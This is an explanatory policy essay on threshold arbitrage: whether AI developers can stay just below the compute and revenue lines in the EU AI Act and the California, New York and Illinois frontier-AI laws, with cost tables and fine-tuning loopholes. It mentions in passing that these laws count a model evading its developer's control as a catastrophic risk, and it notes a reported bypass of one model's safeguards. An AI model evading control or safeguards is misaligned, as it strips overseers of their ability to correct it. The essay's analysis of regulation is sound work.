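# Whether arbitrage around frontier AI thresholds is a serious practical risk

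## Which thresholds define frontier AI, and what exploiting them would mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks from a plain request. Since 2023, the United States federal government, three American states and the European Union have all placed extra duties on companies that train such models, mostly to test them, publish safety plans and report accidents. Lawmakers have mostly identified these models by the amount of computation used to train them, and the states have added a threshold for the developer's yearly revenue. Only developers above the thresholds owe the full set of duties, and the rest owe few or none.

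A fixed legal threshold gives developers a reason to stay under it, as some firms do with tax brackets. The worry is that a developer could train, label or release a model so that the law doesn't cover it, while keeping nearly all of a dangerous model's ability. This is called threshold arbitrage, and how serious a risk it is depends on where the thresholds are and what a developer gains by staying under them.

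### Why lawmakers count computation

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, through a huge amount of arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of that arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of steps. Chip makers instead quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days.

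Total training compute matters because it tracks performance. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute, and with data and parameters to match, make fewer errors on material they have not seen before. What models can do for users also improves, though less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but few dispute that capabilities generally improve with compute.

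Compute is also a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards, whereas tests for dangerous abilities require an existing model. Training runs near the legal thresholds cost many millions of dollars, so universities and small firms rarely come close to them.

Training compute is a rough guide to harm, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends it only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. By one estimate the paper cites, the gain for language models is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. Developers and regulators also haven't settled on one way to count compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, while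 the EU's total also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and urged lawmakers to provide ways of updating them.

### The lines in law

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. Four other laws now set thresholds.

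| Law | Line | In force | Main duties above the line | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | October 2023 to January 2025 | Report training activity and safety-test results to the federal government | None set in the order |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 | Notify the AI Office; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (text as adopted in 2024) |
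| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: published safety framework, regular summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two lines as California | 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
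| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines as California | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Close to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only (text as the state Senate passed it) |

The European threshold is ten times lower than the three American ones, so a model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the European threshold but none of the American ones. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the 10^25 threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies.

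In Europe, *Article 51* of the Act only presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". A provider may contest the classification by showing from the model's abilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*. So a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption but may still be subject to the systemic-risk rules. A developer that crosses the threshold has little room to claim it was surprised. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives providers two weeks to notify the AI Office after they meet the requirement or learn that they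 will, on the reasoning that large training runs take considerable planning.

California, New York and Illinois set firmer thresholds, as none of their laws gives officials a power like the Commission's to cover an individual model that falls below the threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in an archive of AI legislation, a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a "frontier developer", or a "large frontier developer" if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for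 word.

The revenue threshold matters more than its second place in the definitions suggests. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must publish a transparency report, but it needs to contain little more than a product page would: a website, a contact route, the release date, the languages and output types, the intended uses and any general restrictions. The developer must also report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, all three texts apply the million-dollar penalties only to large frontier developers. California lets employees of any frontier developer sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. Otherwise, a company with under $500 million in revenue faces little direct financial risk for breaking these rules, even if its model is far above 10^26 FLOP.

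For a large developer, the main burden is the safety framework, which must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The company must also follow the framework, because breaking its published commitments is a violation.

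New York's law was originally stricter. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records that the original version covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train, and models distilled from them (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs). An amendment dropped the distillation clause and replaced the test for large developers with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

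Some exclusions are deliberate. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but added that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might then need new legislation. New York's law leaves out firms that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers would gain little by relocating, because a legal briefing on Mondaq interprets the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The briefing reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

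The US federal government currently has no compute threshold of its own. A newer executive order from Trump sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and, Mondaq reports, leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

### Capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks

Developers also set their own thresholds, usually based on what a model can do. A capability threshold might be the point at which a model gives an untrained person real help towards making a biological weapon. The company promises to add stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the weights or limits on release, if tests show that a model has reached the threshold.

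Legislatures set compute thresholds, and a developer can tell before training whether a model will cross one. Companies write their own capability thresholds, choose the tests and judge the results, and they can't tell whether a model crosses a threshold until there is a model to test. Capability thresholds are much more directly tied to the danger that worries lawmakers, but they also depend more on the good faith and competence of the company applying them.

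State law now ties the two kinds of threshold together. A developer that crosses the compute and revenue thresholds counts as a large frontier developer, and must define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its published framework. The company still chooses where to set the capability thresholds, and can move them later if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the three state laws, according to Mondaq. A developer whose models stay below 10^26 FLOP therefore avoids both the reporting duties and any state requirement to have capability thresholds.

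### Arbitrage and unintended gaps

Threshold arbitrage means choosing how to build, label or release a model so that it falls outside a legal duty but keeps most of the capability the duty targets. An unintended gap occurs when a powerful model falls outside a duty for reasons unrelated to the law.

Suppose a company with $900 million in revenue has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and plans one at 1.2 × 10^26. To avoid the requirements California would then impose, it cuts the run to 9.5 × 10^25 before training begins and spends the savings on better training data. This is arbitrage because the finished model performs almost as well as the planned one, but California requires no framework or incident reports from the company. The cut removes about a fifth of the compute, and if algorithms do improve by the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months, three months of progress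 would make up the difference.

Now suppose a second company has money for only 4 × 10^25 FLOP and has never looked at SB 53. Its engineers find a more efficient training method, and their model matches one that a richer rival trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. The rival owes the full set of duties and this company owes none in California. Nobody evaded anything, so this is an unintended gap. (Both invented models are above the European line, and their makers would owe duties under the AI Act if they offered them in the EU.)

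The two cases look alike from the outside, since both involve a strong model with a compute figure below the threshold. Both undermine the law's purposes equally, but they need different remedies. Arbitrage calls for rules against avoidance. The states already have some, including one that adds affiliates' revenue together and one that counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the compute total. These rules would not affect the second company, which was not trying to avoid the threshold. Only a different threshold or a different measure would cover its model. A legislature that mistakes one problem for the other may choose the wrong remedy, so evidence of motive matters even though motive does not affect how dangerous a model is. Such evidence could be a company's own statements, a change of plan after a law passes, or bunching, an unusual number of models just under the threshold.

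Two related cases fit neither category. A company that uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^25 has broken the law, which is an enforcement problem. A small firm with a weak model that falls outside the rules is exempt by design.

### What would make the risk serious and practical

Arbitrage is a serious practical risk only if someone has a motive for it, the method works, developers use it, and the resulting loss of oversight matters.

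A developer has a motive to stay below a threshold when it would save more by doing so than it loses in capability, sales or reputation. The penalties in the table are part of that calculation, and they vary widely. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. But only companies that break the rules are fined, so an honest developer would weigh the staff time, audits and disclosure that compliance requires, and the risk that a published commitment later becomes the basis of a lawsuit.

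A way around a threshold works if it is lawful and leaves the model nearly as capable. Splitting a business into subsidiaries doesn't work if they remain under common control, because the states count their revenue together. Using a smaller training run is lawful in the states, but in Europe the developer is still open to designation.

There is only a short record for judging whether developers have exploited the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The threshold triggered federal reporting duties until January 2025, then no duties until California's law took effect. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2026. The developer of a model released in mid-2025 at 9 × 10^25 FLOP was therefore not avoiding any duty then in force at that threshold, although it might have been anticipating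 future laws.

The loss of oversight matters if the model could contribute to the harms that the duties address and if the missing duties would have revealed or prevented something. The public loses little when a developer below the threshold publishes its safety tests anyway, but it loses a good deal when a developer releases a model that could help with a cyberattack and doesn't disclose what its tests found. An unintended gap in coverage can do the same damage, so showing that nobody games the thresholds would not show that they are in the right place.

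## The case that leading developers have little reason to stay below a threshold

Leading AI companies sell what their models can do, and for years the surest way to make a model more capable was to train it with more compute. A company racing for the lead would therefore be foolish to keep a model's training compute under 10^26 FLOP just to avoid the requirements for a safety framework and incident reports. It would lose customers to a rival with a stronger model and save only the salaries of a few compliance staff.

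Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) partly because developers would find them hard to get around. For a given model design and training method, cutting compute produces a weaker and usually less dangerous model, so a developer that stays below the threshold this way ends up with a model that the law has less reason to cover. A threshold based on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) would be easier to game, since a developer could lower the model's score on that one test without changing much else.

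Heim and Koessler treat improvements in algorithms as ordinary progress rather than evasion, because these would happen with or without a threshold. Their claim therefore assumes that the training method stays fixed, which is reasonable when a developer plans a training run but not over the years that a law stays in force.

### The choice as an inequality

Let V be the value of the extra capability that a developer would gain by training above the threshold, after paying for the extra compute. Let C be the cost of complying with the duties that would then apply, and D the cost of any delay that those duties impose on the release. A developer that cares only about money stays below the threshold if

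C + D > V

If V, the net value of the extra compute, is zero or less, the developer would stop below the threshold even without the law. That leaves a gap in the law's coverage that the developer did not intend. The law changes the decision only when V is positive but smaller than C + D, the total cost the law imposes, so a law with low costs will rarely cause arbitrage.

Training costs are the easiest part to estimate. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and a 10^26 run at about $70 million. These figures cover only chip rental for the final pre-training run, at an hourly price they call optimistic. The European Commission put the cost of a 10^25 run at tens of millions of euros. At Heim and Koessler's prices, going from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost a developer about $140 million more in compute.

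Published estimates of compliance costs are few and shaky, but they are all far smaller than that. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work needed to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $300 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $843,000. Rinehart opposed the bill, and the version he used required independent audits, which the final law does not. He took the wide range of estimates as a sign that nobody could predict the cost well.

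When the US Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules under Executive Order 14110, it estimated that the reports would take all the companies involved a combined 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). It thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time. If there were five, each would spend an average of 1,000 hours a year. Companies would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days, which is less than state law now requires of large developers.

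The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained on 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, based the estimate on the heaviest requirements in the European Parliament's draft. The top rate applied to a $70 million training run gives $938,000, though the cost at that rate would be higher because total investment includes more than compute.

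A critic of regulation and an advocate of it both estimated that compliance would cost around $1 million or less for a run at the American threshold. Their agreement is weak evidence, since language models produced one estimate and the other concerned a draft. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". But the estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor to matter to a leading developer. Reuters reported in August 2026, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, that Anthropic's recent sales, projected over a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate the company takes in the estimated cost of $843,000 about every seven minutes. If compliance cost 100 times as much, it would be 0.13% of a year's revenue.

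### What a delay would cost

The argument is much weaker when a duty holds up a release. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue is about $1.25 billion a week. A week's delay would cost the company whatever revenue the new model would have added, which is less than the full $1.25 billion because its existing models would keep selling.

Suppose a model trained above the threshold would add 10% to revenue, or $125 million a week, and the company would replace it after 26 weeks. The model would then add $3.25 billion in revenue. The company could instead train a smaller model below the threshold, release it immediately and keep part of that gain. The table shows how good the smaller model would have to be for this to pay.

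| Duties above the threshold | C + D | Staying below pays if the smaller model keeps more than |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing and reporting only | $0.84 million | 99.97% of the gain |
| Publishing and reporting, at 100 times the estimated cost | $84 million | 97% |
| Publishing and reporting, plus a one-week hold on release | $126 million | 96% |
| Publishing and reporting, plus a 60-day hold | $1.07 billion | 67% |
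| Publishing and reporting, plus a 90-day hold | $1.61 billion | 51% |

The 10% gain and the 26-week life are assumptions, but the company's revenue barely affects the results for the long holds, because a company with more revenue both loses more by waiting and gains more from the larger model. Those results depend mainly on the length of the delay relative to the model's useful life. If developers replaced their models every 13 weeks, a 60-day hold would use up two thirds of that life, and staying below the threshold would be more profitable even if the smaller model kept only 34% of the gain.

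The table also leaves out competition. Customers who switch to a rival during the delay may not come back, so waiting could cost more than the table shows. The cost is lower if every rival has to wait as well, but a company just below a compute threshold could release a model while its rivals above it were still waiting.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the US government to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), a Russian-language news report. If lawmakers attached such a pause to a compute threshold, a leading developer that could keep two thirds of the gain with a smaller model would have a strong reason to build it instead.

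### Which kind of duty today's laws impose

The three state laws mostly require companies to publish and report. California requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) adds that the reports are exempt from public records law and that the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. A company therefore risks less embarrassment by reporting than it might fear.

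Illinois requires a transparency report before a developer releases a new model, but Mondaq notes that the developer can put the required information in a system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with their models. Illinois also requires audits, but these are yearly, so a developer doesn't need an auditor's approval for each release.

New York came closest to a rule that could stop a release. The bill that Rinehart examined barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. In December 2025 the law firm DLA Piper (2025) expected an amendment to remove that ban but could not tell whether a separate duty to implement safeguards would survive. The firm also said nobody knew which safeguards would count as "appropriate" or which risks as "unreasonable". Such vague standards can themselves cause delay, because a cautious company may hold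 a model back until its lawyers are comfortable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law, which has no such ban.

Europe's rules are the most likely to delay a release. A provider that finds a serious problem while assessing its model's systemic risk may need weeks to fix it. Heim and Koessler noted that the duties to reduce risk and secure the model seem to go beyond what a compute threshold should trigger. They hoped the EU's Code of Practice would match safeguards to each model's test results.

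The maximum European fine also adds to C. On $65 billion of revenue, 3% is $1.95 billion, so a 1% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of $19.5 million. Still, staying below the threshold is less attractive in Europe than in the American states, because a developer would have to give up much more compute and the Commission could still designate its model.

Governments can also restrict models without using a compute threshold. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, *AI #173*, that officials acted after Amazon told them about a way around Fable's safeguards. The shutdown had lasted a week when he wrote. The officials were worried about what the model could do, so a smaller training run would have given Anthropic no legal protection.

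### What the companies' conduct shows

Several leading developers have supported laws that set the thresholds, which they might be expected to fight if they wanted to escape them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in California. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in Illinois and, as quoted by Mondaq, called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

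The response to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, was more mixed. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

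Neither Meta's refusal of the Code nor xAI's refusal of two of its chapters was an attempt to get below a threshold. The Act still applies to a company that rejects the Code, and the company must then show compliance in some other way. xAI accepted the one chapter that depends on systemic risk and turned down the two that would apply to it at any level of compute. Meta's refusal does show that a large developer may find the European duties burdensome enough to object in public. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thought the heaviest requirements in an earlier draft were mostly feasible for big companies, though he still had concerns about the draft.

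The endorsements of the state laws are weaker evidence than they seem, because the duties are light. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said it would require few changes from what the vast majority of AI companies were already doing, and he was describing a stricter bill than the one New York ended up with. A company that already publishes system cards and a safety framework gives up little by supporting a law that requires them, and it may gain from having similar rules in every state. An endorsement is good evidence that the company expects C to be small, but it gives almost no indication of what the company would do if the law delayed its releases by two months.

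A developer's support for a rule that would burden it is better evidence, and Anthropic has supported such a rule. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it backed SB 53. Since June 2026 it has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese technology news report. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A company that wanted to avoid regulation by staying below 10^26 would not ask lawmakers to lower the threshold.

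Anthropic has also accepted a delay that no law required, moving the start of pre-training for its next flagship model back six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and its control over the model. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that Amodei called this a precaution rather than a response to any incident, and that he was willing to extend it. If the release slips by six weeks too, the loss would be about $750 million on the assumptions in the table.

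Anthropic has given up capability for safety, which counts against the simplest version of the argument, that a leading company never gives up capability for anything. But it did not do so to avoid paperwork. Amodei also wants the law to impose pauses on Anthropic's rivals, as one would expect if waiting alone put the company at a disadvantage. All of this evidence comes from one company's public statements, and its competitors may think differently.

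### Whether the best model is the one with the most compute

This argument assumes that a developer has to train above the threshold to have the best model, which already looked doubtful in 2024. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in Understanding AI, describes how Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat its larger predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, on several benchmarks. Google's mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro roughly matched its older and larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Larger models are also more expensive to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) for Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so a company that could get most of the ability into a smaller model had little reason to sell the larger one.

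These successes may have depended on larger, unreleased models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that Anthropic had trained a larger model called Claude 3.5 Opus and used it to improve Sonnet. Amodei denied that Sonnet was trained on data from a larger unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. He also said that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the American threshold.

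The dispute matters because the state laws apply to a company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, even if it never releases that model. If SemiAnalysis was right about the method, a company that sold only small models could still count as a frontier developer because of a large one it kept in-house. If Amodei was right, a company could have one of the best models on the market without coming near the threshold.

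More recent evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that the industry limit how far it lowers pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Developers usually lower it with more compute, better data or better methods. Kaplan replied in December 2026 with the figures below, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reproduces. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where higher is better.

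| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss by a clear margin but scored 12 points below o3. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model further by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan's figures show that the model with the best pre-training is not always the most capable, but they measure loss and not compute, so they do not prove that GPT-4.5 used more operations in total than o3.

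Heim and Koessler had partly allowed for this. They cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could help as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20, but they expected that such improvements would not let a model match one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also recommended that regulators count only pre-training, because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total compute.

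That recommendation would now leave a large loophole, since a developer could keep pre-training below the threshold and do much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers to do this. The state laws avoid part of this problem by also counting a developer's later training of its own model. Moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning does not lower that total, so it helps a developer stay below the threshold only if reinforcement learning yields more capability per operation than pre-training.

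For a leading developer, V may be small. McCandlish says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some at the frontier. As long as crossing the threshold only brings duties to publish and report, developers have almost no reason for arbitrage, because a company that stays below to save $843,000 must have thought the larger run was barely worth doing. With a 60-day hold, though, even a company racing for the lead would earn more by staying below the threshold if better methods let a smaller model keep 70% of the larger one's gain.

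## The case that smaller developers and builders of derivative models will use the gaps

People who worry about arbitrage are mostly concerned about mid-tier developers, which train their own general-purpose models some months behind the leaders, and companies that build derivative models from a model someone else has trained. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, pointed out that a developer could hide how much compute it used by spreading a training run over several data centres. He wasn't very worried about OpenAI or another leading company doing this, but asked, "what if some other actor did?" Hiding compute would break the law, but the same concern applies to lawful ways of staying under a threshold.

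The argument starts with compliance costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A safety framework takes roughly as long to write for a small company as for a large one. The highest estimate of first-year compliance costs under New York's bill, $843,000, is trivial for Anthropic but comes to 4.2% of revenue for a firm that takes in $20 million. A small firm may also have less reputation to lose, since journalists and legislators watch it less closely. The point about reputation is conjecture, and a small firm that sells to cautious corporate customers may need their trust more than a famous firm does.

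A small firm can also get much of the extra capability that comes from training above the threshold more cheaply from existing models. This lowers V, the value of gaining that capability through training, in the inequality C + D > V.

This argument is strongest in Europe, because the AI Act has no revenue threshold. For a firm with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is a flat €15 million. That is 30% of a year's sales for a firm that sells €50 million. Some open-weight developers also lose an exemption when they cross 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

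### Fine-tuning

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a developer could borrow capability. It examines four techniques: fine-tuning, reuse of existing models, model expansion and heavy computation at the time of use. The paper predates SB 53 and the EU guidelines, so it tests the techniques against Executive Order 14110, the AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

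Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and it mostly sharpens abilities that the model already has. But a developer could also call a much larger training run fine-tuning. Suppose it trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further on general data. Each amount is below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the total is above it.

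The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. SB 1047 would have counted it only when the starting model was already above 10^26 FLOP and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25. The AI Act, which includes fine-tuning in its total, had the fewest problems here.

Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to count every small adjustment. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, and they took that figure from a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute^−0.15. Measured error varies by about 1% from noise alone, so they looked for the extra compute that would lower it by 2%, enough to be confident of a real improvement:

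0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. If a 10^26 run costs an estimated $100 million, 15% is $15 million, so the rule would spare individuals and small laboratories.

This calculation concerns a model's average error over a broad range of text, but someone who wants a model to be good at one dangerous task may need far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. A 15% rule would therefore miss a small, targeted modification, though it would catch disguised retraining.

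### Who answers for a modified model

SB 53 closes this loophole for a developer that modifies its own model. In AGORA's copy of the text, the compute total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the count as cumulative, so the developer in the example above would have a frontier model, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. New York and Illinois count compute the same way, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

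The law is less clear when one company trains a model and another modifies it. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition of a frontier model. This could mean that the company that modifies the model must have used more than 10^26 FLOP itself, or that the original developer's compute counts towards its total.

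Under a draft of Illinois's SB 315, if an unaffiliated person modified a model, the original developer would not count as the frontier developer of the modified version, but the modifier would if they met the definition with respect to that version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in May, struck out both provisions. The later *SB0315 Engrossed* does not include them.

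Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original posed systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to pose it too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

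Suppose a builder downloads an open-weight model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and adds 10^24 FLOP of its own training. The table shows the legal duties the builder would have after adding that much training, and after adding more. The cost estimates use Heim and Koessler's chip rental prices.

| Compute added | Cost | Share of original | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $0.7 million | 2% | Builder is not a provider | Total 5.1 × 10^25, not a frontier model |
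| 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | 20% | Builder is not a provider | Total 6 × 10^25, not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 40% | Builder is a provider with systemic-risk duties | Total 7 × 10^25, not a frontier model |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $42 million | 120% | Builder is a provider with systemic-risk duties | Total 1.1 × 10^26, a frontier model, but unclear whether the builder is a frontier developer |

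The builder that adds 10^24 FLOP has no provider duties in Europe, and would have to add almost 17 times as much before the European rule applied. The original developer still has systemic-risk duties in Europe if it offered its model there, since an open licence does not remove them. In the three states, nobody has duties for either version, because the original model's 5 × 10^25 FLOP was already below the threshold.

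The European rule oddly lets a builder add up to about 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of this model's training compute, without becoming a provider, although a company that trained a new model with that much compute would exceed the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission defends a relative limit by arguing that the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model, so a fixed limit would be unfair to some builders. That is a fair point, but a third is generous. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a third more compute lowers a model's error by about 4%, twice the improvement at which they thought the added compute should be counted.

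The rule is much stricter for a builder that doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The limit for modifying a systemic-risk model is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. So a builder that added 10^25 FLOP would be a provider if the original developer had kept its figures secret and the builder could not estimate them, but not if the developer had published them.

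There is also a narrow gap just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A builder could take a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The builder wouldn't count as the new model's provider under the Commission's one-third rule, because the added compute is only 31% of the original. This can happen only when the starting model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission could still decide a case differently because the one-third figure is indicative.

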